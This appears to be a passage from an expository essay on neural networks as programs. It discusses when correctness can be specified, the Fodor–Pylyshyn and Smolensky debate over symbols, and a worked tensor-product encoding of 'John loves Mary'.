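The claim about correctness is true of many networks. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes, nobody can mathematically define a correct translation from English into Hindi, although people can often state some properties that a network should have. But for the modular-addition network, simple arithmetic gives the right answer for every possible input, so a wrong answer would be as clear an error as one from a sorting program.

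Explicit rules don't guarantee a definition of correctness either, because whether one exists depends mainly on the task. A learned decision tree that predicts which customers will repay a loan may be readable, but no specification gives the right prediction for a new customer. The same is true of the Python programs that looked for urgent messages.

*Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) brings the two cases together by treating a learning system as a programmer and a network as the program it finds. Training measures how far the program is from a target function, and a correct program is the ideal case of zero difference. This comparison works if the target function is known, but not if there are only examples of it.

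The artefact standard groups the modular-addition network with both versions of exclusive-or and the tree for exclusive-or, because each has an exact specification. It excludes the tree for loans. A language model meets the standard only in part, for example when someone checks whether it has followed a required format. The standard explains what it means for a program to fail, but not why people can read the loan tree so much more easily than the modular-addition network.

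### Implementing symbols or replacing them

Cognitive scientists were debating networks and symbolic programs long before large language models. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They argued that this is because the mind combines symbols according to rules, as a conventional program does. A network that didn't work this way might learn one sentence and not the other. If a network did work this way, they thought, it would only be implementing a symbolic program, as transistors do.

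Paul Smolensky disagreed. He thought networks could be a real alternative, in which rules about symbols describe the behaviour only approximately and an exact account must describe the activity of many units. He compared the rules to Newton's mechanics, which describes everyday objects well but less exactly than quantum mechanics.

Smolensky also showed how a network could store the parts of a sentence without giving each part its own unit. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the roles of lover and loved be (1, 1) and (1, −1). To put a person in a role, the network multiplies each of the person's two numbers by each of the role's two numbers, which gives four values. Adding the values for both people gives the whole sentence:

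| Sentence | John's two units | Mary's two units |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Mary loves John | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

To find the lover in the first sentence, one multiplies each person's units by (1, 1), adds the products and halves the sum. This gives 1 for John and 0 for Mary. No single unit stands for "lover", but the units together contain that information, and the same method works for both sentences. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts exist only for someone who extracts them, so they can't cause the network's behaviour. Later researchers have often tested such claims by changing a network's internal values.

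The compiled exclusive-or is an implementation in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because a symbolic rule existed first and someone translated it. The modular-addition network is closer to Smolensky's account. The rule `(a + b) % 113` describes its answers but not the waves it uses to reach them, and even the formula with five cosines leaves some of its scores unexplained. An engineer could still write those cosines in Python, so an alternative to the usual symbolic method can also be written as explicit code.

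The question is harder to state for large language models, because nobody has a full description of the symbolic computation they might be carrying out. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that a strict test of implementation might require such a description in advance, so that each step could be matched to a physical state. The paper also objects to ignoring networks as "mere implementation", since finding out how a network carries out a symbolic process could be informative in itself. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) adds that networks often compared badly with symbolic systems for much of their history, but have since matched or exceeded people on many long-standing challenges. That success weakens the old suspicion that networks couldn't do such tasks, but it doesn't show whether they use symbols internally to do them.

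The learned decision tree is symbolic by Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard because it applies explicit rules to named values, even though no person wrote it. The compiled exclusive-or is a network whose logic was written by a person. Fodor and Pylyshyn's dispute with connectionists was about the form a computation takes, so it would have been the same if engineers had set every weight by hand.
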